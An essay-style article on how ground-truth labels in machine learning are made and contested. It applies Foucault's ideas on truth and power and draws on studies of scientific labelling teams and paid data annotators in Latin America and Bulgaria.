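# Power, Knowledge and Correct Labels in Machine Learning: Foucault's Claim and Its Critics

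## What is a correct label in machine learning, and who has a hand in it?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. In supervised learning, a very common form, each example comes with an answer, called a label. A chest scan might be labelled "tumour" or "no tumour", and a website comment "hateful" or "not hateful". The labels that a system's builders treat as correct for a task make up its ground truth. The system's training and its later score both depend on these labels.

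People have to supply the labels used in machine learning and decide which ones count as correct. The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) held that societies produce truth under constraint and that truth is inseparable from power. A line of research now applies this view to the companies, instructions and workers behind datasets. Philosophers who defend realism reply that a statement is true or false regardless of who accepts it. Judging between these views requires knowing how a label comes to count as correct.

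### Learning from labels and scoring against them

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, the computer feeds the model an example, compares the output with the label, and calculates a penalty (the "loss") that grows with the gap between them. It then shifts the parameters a little in the direction that shrinks the penalty, and moves on to more examples. For n examples x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, training looks for the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible:

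(1/n) × Σ loss( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

A model could do well on that measure by memorising the answers, so builders hold back part of the labelled data as a test set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the arrangement "one simple trick": anything goes on the training set, and the test set ranks the models. A test set that many research groups share for this purpose is a benchmark. The plainest score is accuracy:

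accuracy = test examples where the model's answer matches the label ÷ all test examples

Both formulas contain the label, y, but not the tumour or hateful comment itself. A model with 95% accuracy matches its labels 95 times in 100, and where a label is wrong, the model scores higher by repeating the mistake.

### Four decisions behind a label

Someone must decide which categories exist. A widely used dataset from the 1980s sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, based on a field guide. It groups mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) recount the case in *Position* and add that nobody can now tell from the data which mushrooms those were.

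Someone must also decide what falls under each category. The same paper describes a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, in which a crater was "fresh" if one image showed the spot without it and a later image showed it there. A recently formed crater did not qualify, even if it looked new, when no camera had photographed the spot beforehand. The permitted categories and the rules for applying them form the label scheme. The requester, meaning the company or researcher who commissions the labels, usually writes it.

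Labels also depend on who assigns them. Annotators may be crowd workers, company employees or specialists. The choice of specialist matters too, because radiologists disagree with one another about the same image, and a single radiologist may read it differently the second time. Högberg and colleagues note that developers may prefer labels from elite hospitals.

The fourth decision is how to settle disagreement between annotators. Many projects take a majority vote, and some discard the examples on which annotators split; such a rule is called aggregation. Even a researcher who labels everything alone has made all four decisions, the last by being the only voter. The resulting paper may not report them. VentureBeat's *Data labeling for AI research is highly inconsistent, study finds* describes a survey of published research in which a plurality of the studies gave no information about who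 had done the labelling.

### Ten comments and a map of Mars

Suppose a classifier reads ten comments and flags the first three as hateful. Those three call for violence against an ethnic group, the next three repeat insulting stereotypes about it, and the last four discuss the weather. A narrow definition of hate covers only the calls for violence, while a broad one also covers the stereotypes.

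| | Comments 1–3 | Comments 4–6 | Comments 7–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answer | hateful | not hateful | not hateful | |
| Narrow ground truth | hateful | not hateful | not hateful | 10/10 = 100% |
| Broad ground truth | hateful | hateful | not hateful | 7/10 = 70% |

The classifier gave the same ten answers each time. A rival that flags comments 1 to 6 would score 70% under the narrow definition and 100% under the broad one, so whoever writes the definition also determines which of the two products scores higher.

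Something similar happened in planetary science. To help choose a landing site for the European Space Agency's Rosalind Franklin rover, a team built NOAH-H, a neural network that assigns every pixel of an orbital photograph to one of 14 terrain types. Experts labelled about 1,500 small squares of Martian surface by hand, and the team kept a tenth of them for testing. Högberg and colleagues use the case to show that ground truths are contingent. They report that a first model reached only 74% accuracy on 14 classes, and that the team then trained a new model on 5 coarser classes, which reached 92%.

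The team's own reports differ from this account on two points. First, the figures are values of mean intersection over union, a measure of overlap that is stricter than accuracy in the sense above. For each class, the number of pixels that both the model and the experts assign to it is divided by the number that either assigns to it, and the results are averaged over the classes. (For "hateful" in the ten comments, the overlap is 3/3 under the narrow definition and 3/6 under the broad one.) Second, there seems to have been only one model. According to Barrett, Balme, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*, the final run of the network produced both numbers, 74.15% for the full list and 92.33% for the grouped classes.

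The correction makes the example stronger, because the 18 points came from merging categories, without any further learning. Many of the surface types blend into one another, and most of the network's errors confused similar types in the same group. Mistaking one grade of rough bedrock for another therefore counts as an error with 14 classes but as correct with 5. The team also checked a sample of locations by eye and judged 53% correct at the exact pixel and 72% correct for the surrounding landscape. The figure rose to 88% after the classes were merged.

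According to Högberg and colleagues, nobody can say which list of categories is right without knowing what the map is for. *Mawrth Vallis, Mars, classified using the NOAH-H deep-learning terrain classification system* (2023) explains that the mapping team designed its categories around whether a rover could drive over the ground. A planner worried about wheels slipping in loose sand needs some distinctions that a geologist might ignore, and vice versa.

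### "Ground truth" before machine learning

Remote sensing, which includes mapping a surface from orbit, brought the term "ground truth" into technical use. If an aerial photograph seemed to show wheat, someone went to the field to check. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced the phrase to an English poem of 1833, where it meant a fundamental truth. The technical sense appeared much later, in American intelligence files. A February 1964 report on aerial surveillance defines the term in a footnote as determining the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. Another, from January, uses it without explanation, which suggests that military readers already knew it. Civilian scientists were using it in print by 1965.

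The term "ground truth" drew objections early. In *Thermography*, written for the US Geological Survey, Williams (1972) traced it to military reconnaissance jargon and wanted it purged from the literature. He complained that it suggested an interpreter need only look at a thing on the ground to learn the truth about it. He proposed "field observations" instead, but this had little effect. Woodhouse counted about 6,000 remote sensing articles that use the term in their title, abstract or keywords, and some 22,000 in computer science and engineering.

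His own objection comes from the theory of measurement. An international standard on accuracy distinguishes the true value of a quantity, which may be impossible to know exactly, from an "accepted reference value" that stands in for it. Scientists use "ground truth" to mean the reference value, which is usually a measurement with less uncertainty than the one under test. But the word "truth" implies realism, a value that exists independently of what anybody knows. The true value and the reference value are even harder to tell apart in fields that compare a model with a reference dataset, because the ground truth there is "by design" the right answer, as Woodhouse puts it. A surveyor who doubts the label "wheat" can go back to the field, but it is much less clear what one would check the label "hateful" against.

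### Ground-truthing in a laboratory

Florian Jaton, a social scientist at the University of Lausanne, watched a ground truth being made. For *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017), Jaton followed two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher at a European image-processing laboratory from November 2013 to June 2014. They worked on saliency detection, which means getting a computer to find the parts of a picture that draw the eye.

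What draws the eye varies from person to person, and until 2007 the field had no ground truth for ordinary photographs and so no agreed way to rank its algorithms. That year another team made the problem tractable by narrowing "salient" to mean the one object that first attracts attention. The team picked 20,840 photographs that it judged to contain a single such object, asked three people to draw a box around it, and kept the roughly 13,000 on which the boxes largely coincided. Researchers compared later algorithms on these terms for years.

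Jaton's three researchers found such pictures unrealistically tidy. They wanted cluttered scenes that included faces, and labels that gave degrees of importance instead of a yes or no. They gathered 800 photographs, 632 of them with people's faces, and debated leaving out well-known basketball players, because an annotator who recognised a player would mark the face for that reason. Thirty crowd workers then drew tens of thousands of rectangles, at a cost of about $950. The researchers overlaid the rectangles, kept the regions where enough of them overlapped, and spent a week tracing exact outlines by hand. One of them said that where people look was "a really fuzzy decision", but he thought the tracing was uncontroversial because nobody would argue about where a tree ends.

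Their model outperformed every published alternative they tried on the new ground truth, but the conference rejected the paper. The reviewers objected that the researchers had tested the model only on data they had made themselves. The researchers said among themselves that a comparison on the older benchmarks made no sense because those contained hardly any faces. Jaton adds that their model would have lost that comparison. A year later, they submitted the same model and dataset to a smaller conference, now presenting the dataset as the main contribution, and won the prize for best short paper.

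Jaton concludes that two algorithms built for different targets can be called different, but not better or worse. His sympathy for the researchers leads him to pass rather quickly over the reviewers' worry. A team that chooses both the test and its correct answers can always come first, and an established benchmark is trusted partly because the people competing on it did not create it. But the reviewers did not show that the old definition of saliency was better. They asked for results on it because the field used it.

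Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, calls this work ground-truthing. He defines it as the practices that attest to the correctness of a method of calculation, and divides it into defining the problem, assembling the data and labelling the targets. Much of it takes place before any annotator sees an example. He also argues that no learning system could do without it, citing the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who showed in 1980 that a learner with no bias can only look up cases it has already stored. Mitchell used "bias" to mean the assumptions that let a learner generalise beyond its examples, and Jaton himself extended the term to cover the labels. Even without that extension, a supervised model still needs an answer from outside itself.

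Systems that learn without labels still depend partly on human judgment. A language model begins by predicting the next word of existing text, which nobody has to annotate. But Jaton observes in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, that developers still evaluate such systems against human-made targets, and that most commercial ones also include supervised parts.

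### Where labels come from in 2026

Crowds of workers still supply many labels. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, drew on about 49,000 workers in 167 countries, who confirmed whether a given thing appeared in a picture. Experts supply labels that require specialist knowledge. Högberg and colleagues mention neurologists who spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices. Developers then treated the painted slices as the true values. Experts also have to work to reach agreement. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), a study of expert labelling teams that Högberg and colleagues quote, describes the meanings of labels as "malleable, changeable, and negotiable".

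Chatbot training added a new kind of annotator, the preference rater, who reads two or more answers to the same request and says which is better. The label here records a person's choice, and the model learns to produce what raters choose. When OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 this way in 2022, it employed 40 contractors, whom its researchers described as "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" the system would affect. Increasingly, another model does the rating, grading each answer against written criteria. This removes the annotator, but someone still writes the criteria, and the grading model learned its standards partly from earlier human labels.

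Sensor readings still depend on human judgement, because someone has chosen the instrument, its position and what to do with the readings. Högberg and colleagues cite open collections of MRI scans whose undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy; the model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. Researchers can also create the correct answer themselves, for instance by inserting artificial nodules into real lung scans, so they know exactly where the nodules are.

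For code and mathematics, the label can come from a machine that follows fixed rules, without an annotator's judgment or a vote. A software test runs a model's program and reports whether it passes or fails. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. People still choose the tests, which may omit an important case, and translate the theorem into the checker's language, which may slightly change its meaning. Once the tests and the translation are fixed, the result does not depend on the status of the person who requested it.

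Labels can therefore conflict in different ways. A mushroom of unknown edibility is either poisonous or not, and labelling it "poisonous" did not change that. The long and short lists of Martian terrain can both be correct, much as a street plan and a road atlas can. Comment 4 is a harder case. A platform that adopts the narrow definition can train all its models not to flag the comment, and a regulator that uses the broad one can count this as an error in every model. When two ground truths differ in this way, is one of them right, or does one merely have more authority behind it?

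## What did Foucault say about truth and power?

Foucault wrote about asylums, hospitals, prisons and schools. His best-known statement on truth is *Truth and Power*, an interview he gave in 1976 to Alessandro Fontana and Pasquale Pasquino, who edited his work in Italian. It came out in Italy in 1977, and English readers know it from *Power/Knowledge* (1980), a collection of his interviews and lectures. Most of the lines on truth that were later disputed come from his answer to the last question, which he gave in writing.

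A reviewer of the collection in The New York Review of Books described such interviews as a French way of presenting unfinished work, and preferred Foucault's long books because they contain more facts. Likewise, the interview defines his terms for discussing truth, but most of the evidence for his views is in the books.

### Psychiatry instead of physics

Foucault told his interviewers that the political status of science was one of the great problems when he was a student in the early 1950s. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, had won Stalin's backing for a theory of heredity that rejected genetics, and biologists who disagreed had lost their posts. The affair made people ask how power affects knowledge, and Foucault had to choose a science in which to study that question.

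Foucault thought that asking how theoretical physics or organic chemistry relates to a society's political and economic structures would pose "an excessively complicated question". He chose psychiatry instead because the question looked easier to answer there. Psychiatry's scientific standing was low, and its practice was closely tied to institutions, economic demands and efforts to keep social order. He later asked the same question about medicine, which he considered a much more solid science but just as closely tied to society.

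This choice limits what his histories can show. Even if politics shaped the categories of the asylum, it may not have shaped the periodic table, and Foucault did not argue that it had. He did not exempt chemistry either, but said only that it was too hard a place to start.

Labels in machine learning cover the same range. A proof checker's result is near the chemistry end, while "hateful" or "likely to reoffend" is much closer to psychiatry, so an argument based on asylums applies more readily to hate speech than to mathematics. Foucault returned to the contrast in January 1977, in another interview in the collection. He said psychiatrists had taken his history of their field as an attack on them, yet a similar history of biology does not work as an "anti-biology". He wondered whether psychiatry was simply "not on good terms with its own history".

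### Power that produces

By 1976, Foucault thought the common view of power as the ability to forbid was far too narrow. He told Fontana and Pasquino that his own early book on madness had relied on this view, because it assumed a lively, talkative madness that psychiatry then silenced. If power only forbade things, he asked, why would anyone obey it? He thought that power lasts because it also "induces pleasure, forms knowledge, produces discourse" (a discourse is, roughly, an organised way of speaking about a subject). Readers of Foucault call this productive power.

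His example is the eighteenth-century campaign to stop children masturbating. Foucault found that the period's medical books and manuals for parents discussed children's sexuality constantly, contrary to the usual story that respectable society refused to mention it until Freud discovered it. Parents learned from these books that their children's sex was a fundamental problem and that they had to keep watch, and children learned to see their own bodies as a problem. Foucault thought the campaign excited the children and sexualised family life, whatever the campaigners had intended.

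Foucault looked for this kind of power in relations between parents and children, teachers and pupils, and doctors and patients. He argued that the state rests on these relations, and that such power does not belong to a ruler or even to the state. He complained that political theorists were still obsessed with the sovereign who lays down the law: "We need to cut off the King's head." Someone who applies this to labelling would examine the requester's right to reject an answer, but also the instructions, pay rules and screen layout, which shape what annotators write even when nobody forbids them anything.

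### The norm and the examination

In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault (1977) traces this kind of power through the schools, barracks and hospitals of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He contrasts a court, which judges people by a law that divides acts into permitted and forbidden, with a teacher or officer, who judges them by a norm. Applying a norm means setting a minimum, an average or an ideal and measuring how far each person is from it.

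The École Militaire in Paris graded its pupils by conduct and marked each grade with different epaulettes. The "very good" wore silver, the good wore red silk and silver, the mediocre wore red wool and the bad wore brown wool. For a time there was also a "shameful" class, dressed in sackcloth. Officers and teachers reported on the boys frequently, and boys were moved up or down on the basis of these reports. The Brothers of the Christian Schools, a Catholic teaching order, used a points system. A boy given a penance worth six points could cancel it with a privilege worth ten and keep the remaining four points.

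An examination combines this grading with close observation. In 1661 the Hôtel-Dieu, a Paris hospital, required its physician to visit every day, and in 1771 it appointed one who lived there. As the visits became longer and more regular, the hospital changed from little more than a poorhouse into a place where doctors trained. Doctors came to rely less on the authority of old texts and more on their patients.

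Foucault describes three effects of the examination. First, it keeps people always in view while the power over them stays hidden, whereas kings had put themselves on display. Second, it produces files on the people examined. Third, these files make each person a "case" whom an official can describe, compare with others and correct. With enough files, officials could calculate averages and set norms. Foucault suspected that the sciences of man began in these "ignoble" archives.

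Foucault argued that the doctors' authority over the wards was one of the things that let them learn. This does not make the resulting knowledge false, and by his own account the hospital examination helped medicine to advance.

Near the start of the book, Foucault asks readers to give up the idea that knowledge can grow only where power relations are suspended. He writes that every power relation has a matching field of knowledge, and that all knowledge both presupposes and creates power relations. He calls this mutual dependence power/knowledge. Evidence supports the principle as a summary of the hospital and the school, but as a claim about all knowledge it goes well beyond the cases in the book and fits awkwardly with his caution about physics.

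Foucault rejected the idea that knowledge simply is power, though the name has led some readers to think so. In a 1983 interview with Gérard Raulet, he pointed out that if the two were identical, he would not have needed to study the relation between them. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who spent a year of his Paris seminar on Foucault's work after Foucault's death, agreed. Deleuze (1986) describes knowledge and power as two practices that presuppose each other, but neither reduces to the other. On this reading, someone who has shown whose interests a label scheme serves still has to ask what the labels get right.

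### Genealogy and dispositif

Foucault called his kind of history genealogy. In *Truth and Power* he defines it as history that explains how bodies of knowledge and their objects came about, without relying on a knowing subject who stands outside history or stays the same throughout it. A genealogist of delinquency, for example, asks how courts, prisons and experts came to treat some people as a type, rather than assuming that the type had always existed and criminologists discovered it.

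In a lecture of January 1976, Foucault gave a second definition of genealogy, as the joining of archival scholarship to what he called subjugated knowledges. These are kinds of knowledge that experts dismiss as naive or unscientific, such as those of psychiatric patients, nurses and delinquents. Together, the two recover the memory of conflicts left out of official accounts. Foucault called genealogies "anti-sciences", and explained that they mainly opposed the power that comes with the standing of an organised science, rather than the science's contents, methods or concepts. When people were anxious to prove that Marxism was a science, he asked which kinds of knowledge they wanted to disqualify.

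Jaton's study of the image-processing laboratory resembles a genealogy because it traces the field's accepted ground truth back to one team that narrowed the meaning of a word. A genealogy of the label "hateful" would need similar material: early drafts of the definition, user complaints, legal advice, and the objections of annotators who lost the argument.

Such a history uncovers what Foucault called a dispositif, which his English translators render as "apparatus". In a 1977 conversation with a group of psychoanalysts, he described it as a network that connects things as different as discourses, institutions, buildings, laws, administrative measures, scientific statements and moral principles. A dispositif forms in response to an urgent need, but it may survive by serving purposes that nobody planned.

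Foucault's example is the prison, which came to seem the most rational response to crime. In practice, prisons concentrated offenders and turned them into professional criminals, which created a closed criminal milieu that had not existed in that form before. From about the 1830s, others used this milieu for their own ends, for instance to make money from prostitution. Foucault insists that no mastermind had foreseen any of this.

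For a comment filter, the dispositif would include the definition of hate, the annotation software, the contract with the labelling firm, the law that worries the company's lawyers, and the advertisers who threaten to leave. It would also include later uses of the dataset. A team might build the dataset to keep advertisers happy, and other researchers might then adopt it as a benchmark for hate in general.

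### A regime of truth for hateful comments

The passage people most often apply to machine learning comes from the written part of *Truth and Power*. Foucault writes that "truth is a thing of this world" and that every society has its own "régime of truth". He lists five elements of such a regime.

Suppose a video platform wants to filter comments automatically. Its policy team writes a guide using the narrow definition of hate, under which only calls for violence count. A contractor then hires annotators to label 20,000 comments. Each of Foucault's five elements has a counterpart in the project:

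| Element of a regime of truth | In the labelling task |
|---|---|
| The kinds of discourse that a society accepts and treats as true | Each answer must be "hateful" or "not hateful". The form has no space for "it depends who is speaking". |
| The mechanisms and authorities for telling true statements from false ones | Three annotators vote on each comment. A policy manager can overrule the vote. |
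| The means of sanctioning each | The contractor pays for accepted answers, and lowers the rating of annotators whose answers the manager rejects. |
| The techniques that people value as ways of reaching the truth | The company trusts independent readings and high agreement between annotators. It does not consult the groups that the comments are about. |
| The status of those who say what counts as true | The manager's reading becomes the final label. An annotator's reading is one vote in three. |

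Suppose another comment repeats an insulting stereotype about an ethnic group but doesn't call for violence. Two annotators grew up hearing the stereotype, so they recognise it and choose "hateful". They outvote the third, who follows the guide and chooses "not hateful", but the manager checks the guide and reverses the result. The two annotators' ratings drop. One of them writes to explain what the stereotype means, but the project has no procedure for handling explanations. In Foucault's terms, what this annotator knows is a subjugated knowledge. A researcher who downloads the dataset a year later sees only a 0, for "not hateful", and no record of the disagreement.

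Nobody in this story lied. The manager applied a published rule correctly, and the company may have had good reasons for the narrow definition. Foucault distrusted the concept of ideology partly because it leads people to look for a truth hidden by deception. The five elements instead direct attention to ordinary procedures, and they are useful for finding where someone made a choice.

They do not settle whether the comment is hateful. The mushroom dataset fits the same headings, since it has two permitted answers, a field guide and a rule for doubtful species. The label "poisonous" is also part of a regime of truth, but a deadly mushroom would remain deadly under any other regime. The list applies both to labels that depend on an independent fact and to labels that may not, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

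Foucault then describes the regime in "societies like ours", where truth centres on scientific discourse and the institutions that produce it. He says a few large organisations control most of the production and circulation of truth, and names the university, the army, writing and the media. A list made today would have to include the companies that commission datasets.

### What he meant by "truth"

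In some lines of the written answer, Foucault seems to deny that anything is true independently of power. He writes that truth "is produced only by virtue of multiple forms of constraint". Later he calls the hope of freeing truth from every system of power a chimera, because "truth is already power".

Between these two remarks he explains that by truth he means "the ensemble of rules according to which the true and the false are separated", not "the ensemble of truths which are to be discovered and accepted". His definition also includes the effects of power that attach to whatever passes as true. He says "once again" when giving it, as if it had applied all along.

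Under Foucault's definition of "truth", the first quotation means that constraint produces the rules by which people sort statements into true and false. Universities, courts and journals all have such rules, and people with authority maintain them. Likewise, "truth is already power" means that whoever satisfies the rules gains authority. With the ordinary meaning of "truth", the first quotation would imply that without constraint the earth would not go round the sun, which is much harder to believe.

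Foucault is partly to blame for the confusion. Nearly everyone uses "truth" for the things to be discovered, but he used it for the procedures for discovering them, and then wrote sentences that are striking mainly because readers assume the ordinary meaning. He also said little about the things to be discovered, and his definition leaves open whether they exist independently of the procedures.

He is also modest about his answer, writing that it "must seem very confused and uncertain" and that readers should take it as a hypothesis. He ends with a few propositions, which he calls "not firm assertions, but simply suggestions to be further tested and evaluated". In one, he describes truth as a system of procedures for producing, regulating and circulating statements. In another, truth and power have a circular relation, in which systems of power produce and sustain truth, and truth brings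 about effects of power that in turn extend truth. He does not explain what would count as a test. Labelling projects make a test possible because they often leave records: the guide, the votes, the rejected answers and the payments. Somebody can use these to check whether a change in who holds authority changed the labels, and whether it changed anything else.

### Three claims about labels

Writers who apply Foucault to machine learning may be making any of three claims. The selection claim is that power decides which labels people adopt and enforce. The making claim is that labelling people, and acting on the labels, changes what is true of those people. The truth claim, which goes further, is that for a label to be correct is just for those with power to accept it, and there is no further fact for it to match.

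The selection claim has the firmest support in Foucault's texts. His five elements of a regime of truth all concern selection, as does his definition of truth as a set of rules. He makes a similar point about the history of medicine. Up to the end of the eighteenth century doctors had one way of speaking and seeing, and within twenty-five or thirty years they had another. He says this was a change in the rules for forming statements that count as scientific and are "hence capable of being verified or falsified by scientific procedures". On this account the rules determine which statements can be tested, but they need not determine the results. Similarly, the platform's narrow definition fixes the question that annotators answer, but they can still answer it wrongly.

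Most of the support for the making claim comes from Foucault's histories. In *Discipline and Punish*, he calls the individual "a reality fabricated by this specific technology of power". The technology is discipline, which includes watching, grading and examining people. Earlier in the book, he writes that it would be wrong to call the modern "soul" an illusion, because methods of punishment and supervision produce it. By "soul" he means roughly the inner character that judges and psychiatrists assess. The criminal milieu that came out of the prisons is a more concrete example, and the easiest for a historian to check.

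A platform could do the same on a small scale. Suppose it labels a user "toxic" after a few rude comments and hides their posts. The user moves to a forum where insults are normal, picks up the habit, and comes back much ruder. The label now fits better, partly because the platform applied it. But it fits because of how the user now behaves, and someone with no authority over anyone could confirm this by reading the comments. The making claim therefore gives no support to the truth claim, because it depends on there being a fact about the user that the label can match or fail to match.

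If the truth claim held for hate speech, the comment with the stereotype would not be hateful as long as the platform's managers, or whoever else held the power, accepted the label "not hateful". It would become hateful when they changed their minds, and they could never discover that they had been wrong. The lines about constraint and about truth being power seem to suggest the truth claim. So does Foucault's earlier remark in the interview that he wants to see how "effects of truth" arise within discourses that "in themselves are neither true nor false". If a discourse is neither true nor false in itself, it may seem that only acceptance could make it one or the other.

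Each of these passages also has a weaker reading. The lines about truth change meaning if the reader replaces "truth" with "rules". In the earlier remark, Foucault uses "discourse" to mean something as large as psychiatry, with its vocabulary, methods and experts. A whole vocabulary, like the metric system, is neither true nor false, but a statement made in it can be either.

Interpreters disagree over whether Foucault held the truth claim. In the reference entry *Truth*, Don T. Deere reads him as displacing the correspondence theory, which holds that knowledge must match objects that already exist. On this reading, the truth of madness is "the very reality produced by a game of truth", or regime, which is a stronger claim than selection. Yet Deere also reports that Foucault did not set out to call the science of mental illness true or false, and that he was interested only in games of truth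 about human beings. The entry quotes an interview in which Foucault says he is studying "not the production of true utterances but the establishment of domains" in which people can sort true from false. Much of what sounds like the truth claim in this reading may be the making claim, applied to objects such as madness that institutions helped create.

Critics who attribute the truth claim to Foucault ask how his own histories could then be true. He seems to have anticipated the question. In the January 1977 interview, he said that he had never written anything but fictions, but that he did not mean truth was therefore absent from them.

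The selection and making claims can be true even if the truth claim is false. For example, the annotator who wrote to explain the stereotype could agree that the manager's authority settled the label and that the filter will change how people on the platform write, but still think the label is wrong.

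## Who decides the correct label in paid data work?

People who label data for a living describe disputes like the hypothetical one in which a manager overruled annotators who recognised a stereotype. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), the fullest study of such disputes, uses Foucault's vocabulary. It examines three online platforms that give tasks to workers in Venezuela (called Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub in the study) and an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires that employs its annotators (called Alamo).

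Between 2019 and 2021, the researchers collected 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews, 41 with data workers and the rest with managers and requesters. They also watched annotators at work in Alamo's office and signed up to the platforms to try the tasks themselves. Because a dispositif is a network of different kinds of things, they analysed texts (the instructions), practices (how workers, managers and requesters interacted) and objects (the software, scores and records), and asked how these fit together. They describe their use of the term as methodological rather than theoretical, so a reader can accept the findings without accepting Foucault's views on truth.

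### American categories for Latin American annotators

One requester wanted workers to label faces by race for a facial recognition system. The options were White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. Workers could choose "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race. Many of the Latin American workers told Miceli and Posada that these categories made no sense to them. Nearly everyone in Venezuela is "Latinx or Hispanic" in American usage, whatever their colour.

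Other tasks reflected the same assumptions. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and every example of a "mail truck" belonged to the US Postal Service. In a task about racist images, Miceli and Posada found a meme of cartoon figures in Jewish skullcaps inside an oven. The requester had told workers not to count such content as racist.

Miceli and Posada think legal risk explains much of this. In *The data-production dispositif*, a summary of their work written for the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, they write that most hate-speech labels cover only the groups protected by US law, because most social media companies are based in the US. The labels therefore leave out caste and economic class, even if the filter will be used in countries where these matter a great deal.

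Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts for Workerhub, gave the study's best-known example. He said that the requester would not consider "kick the latinos out" hateful, that a Latino would read the sentence differently, and that the requester marks answers wrong if they differ from its own view. This is one worker's account, but another hate-speech guide in the same study counts any "discrimination, disparagement, negativity, or violence" based on a protected attribute, which ought to include hostility to Latinos. Gonzalo's requester may have used a narrower definition, or it may have misapplied a broad one and so been wrong by its own standard.

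Many schemes offered only two answers, sometimes with a third that was narrower than it looked. In one task, workers marked a boxed face as male or female, or as "Other" if there was no face in the box. "Other" was therefore only for software errors, and the scheme had no label for a person who was neither male nor female.

A guide for labelling street scenes did not at first cover people lying down. It counted people sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge as pedestrians. The requester then added the label "pedestrian lying down" for people lying on benches and for people lying or sitting on the ground. Miceli and Posada conclude that the requester had forgotten that some people sleep on the street. Under the revised guide, annotators must label someone sitting on the pavement as lying down.

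### Accuracy as agreement with the client

In one set of instructions, the requester tells workers that it values their individual opinion, then warns at the end that those who give low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". Miceli and Posada found that in practice a response counted as accurate if it matched what the client believed to be true. A machine-learning engineer at a German company that buys labels described noise to them as "what doesn't fit your guidelines".

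The platforms turn this idea into a number, which Tasksource and Workerhub display at the top of the worker's screen:

worker's accuracy = answers the platform judges correct ÷ answers submitted

The software checks answers in three ways. It shows a worker the same item again later to see whether the answer has changed. It mixes in items that already have labels and compares the worker's answers with them. It also compares workers' answers with one another and treats the most common answer as correct. For this last check, Miceli and Posada rely partly on earlier observations of another platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk.

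A worker who marks "kick the latinos out" as hateful every time it appears passes the test of consistency. But if the requester has already labelled the sentence "not hateful", the worker fails the comparison with existing labels. The worker also fails the comparison with other workers if most of them have learned what the requester wants.

Workers do learn it, often from one another. In Facebook, WhatsApp and Discord groups, they share guides on how to keep a high score and avoid a ban, written in Spanish because most of them know little English. These shared guides make the comparison between workers less informative. Agreement is some evidence that workers are right if they judged independently, but workers who use the same guide will also agree where it is mistaken.

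Yolima, who worked for Tasksource, said members of the groups also tell each other to avoid a task if a bug will flag them as mistaken "even if you have done everything ok". She needed the platform's approval to be paid but did not think its approval made an answer right.

Workers have few ways to pass such knowledge on. They usually choose labels from a menu they cannot add to, and of the three platforms, only Clickrating gave them room for comments. Juan, a Workerhub worker whose accuracy had been high, lost access to his account and the money in it. He said he did not ask why because people who ask questions get banned.

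### Poverty and obedience

Platform workers in Venezuela earned about $20 a week on average, while the country's minimum wage was, by their account, around $1 a month. Prices had risen by some 3,000% in 2020, and the platforms paid in dollars. Olivia, a Tasksource worker with diabetes, bought her own insulin and had no other income. The platforms withheld pay until a worker had earned between $5 and $12, so a worker banned just before that point lost the pay for work already done.

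Alamo paid a regular salary, equivalent to $1.70 an hour in 2019, which was Argentina's legal minimum. It recruited from poor neighbourhoods as part of its stated mission. A project manager said the company preferred not to hire candidates if interviewers thought they could find a job elsewhere. The policy was meant to help people with few opportunities, but it also gave Alamo a workforce that could not easily leave. Even so, the workers Miceli and Posada interviewed there were satisfied, and several were proud to have a desk job. They had also organised to win permanent posts with benefits.

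Tasksource trained newcomers in an unpaid, week-long course it called a boot camp. Cecilia, who took the course, remembered being advised to "think like a machine and not like a human". Her instructors justified this by saying that if an annotator labels a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car trained on that label might treat it as one, and the annotator would be to blame for any resulting crash.

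Miceli and Posada conclude that poverty and dependence leave workers no choice but to obey instructions, even ones that make no sense to them. The interviews give good evidence that workers feared losing income. But the police car example complicates the argument, because the annotator who obeys also gives the true answer. Fear can explain why workers follow an instruction, but it isn't evidence of whether the instruction is bad.

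### Labels that looked obvious

Two years earlier, Miceli had explained annotators' compliance differently. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) observed annotation companies in Buenos Aires and in Sofia, Bulgaria, and held 24 interviews. They took their theory from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used "symbolic power" to mean the authority to impose classifications that reflect the interests of whoever is dominant but that people come to accept as natural.

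A client asked a company in Sofia to label faces by sex, age group and ethnicity. The options for ethnicity were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. There was no Middle Eastern category, though about 98% of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East. Ali, who ran the project, was puzzled when the interviewer kept asking how anyone could tell such things from a photograph. He said the work was easy, zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes to show how he judged her age, and added that none of the annotators had asked him anything.

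In Buenos Aires, a potential client gave annotators video of a petrol station and let them invent their own vehicle categories. They worried about whether a sports utility vehicle was a car and whether ambulances needed their own class, but most of all about what the client would want. One reviewer, Elisabeth, recalled an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client corrected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

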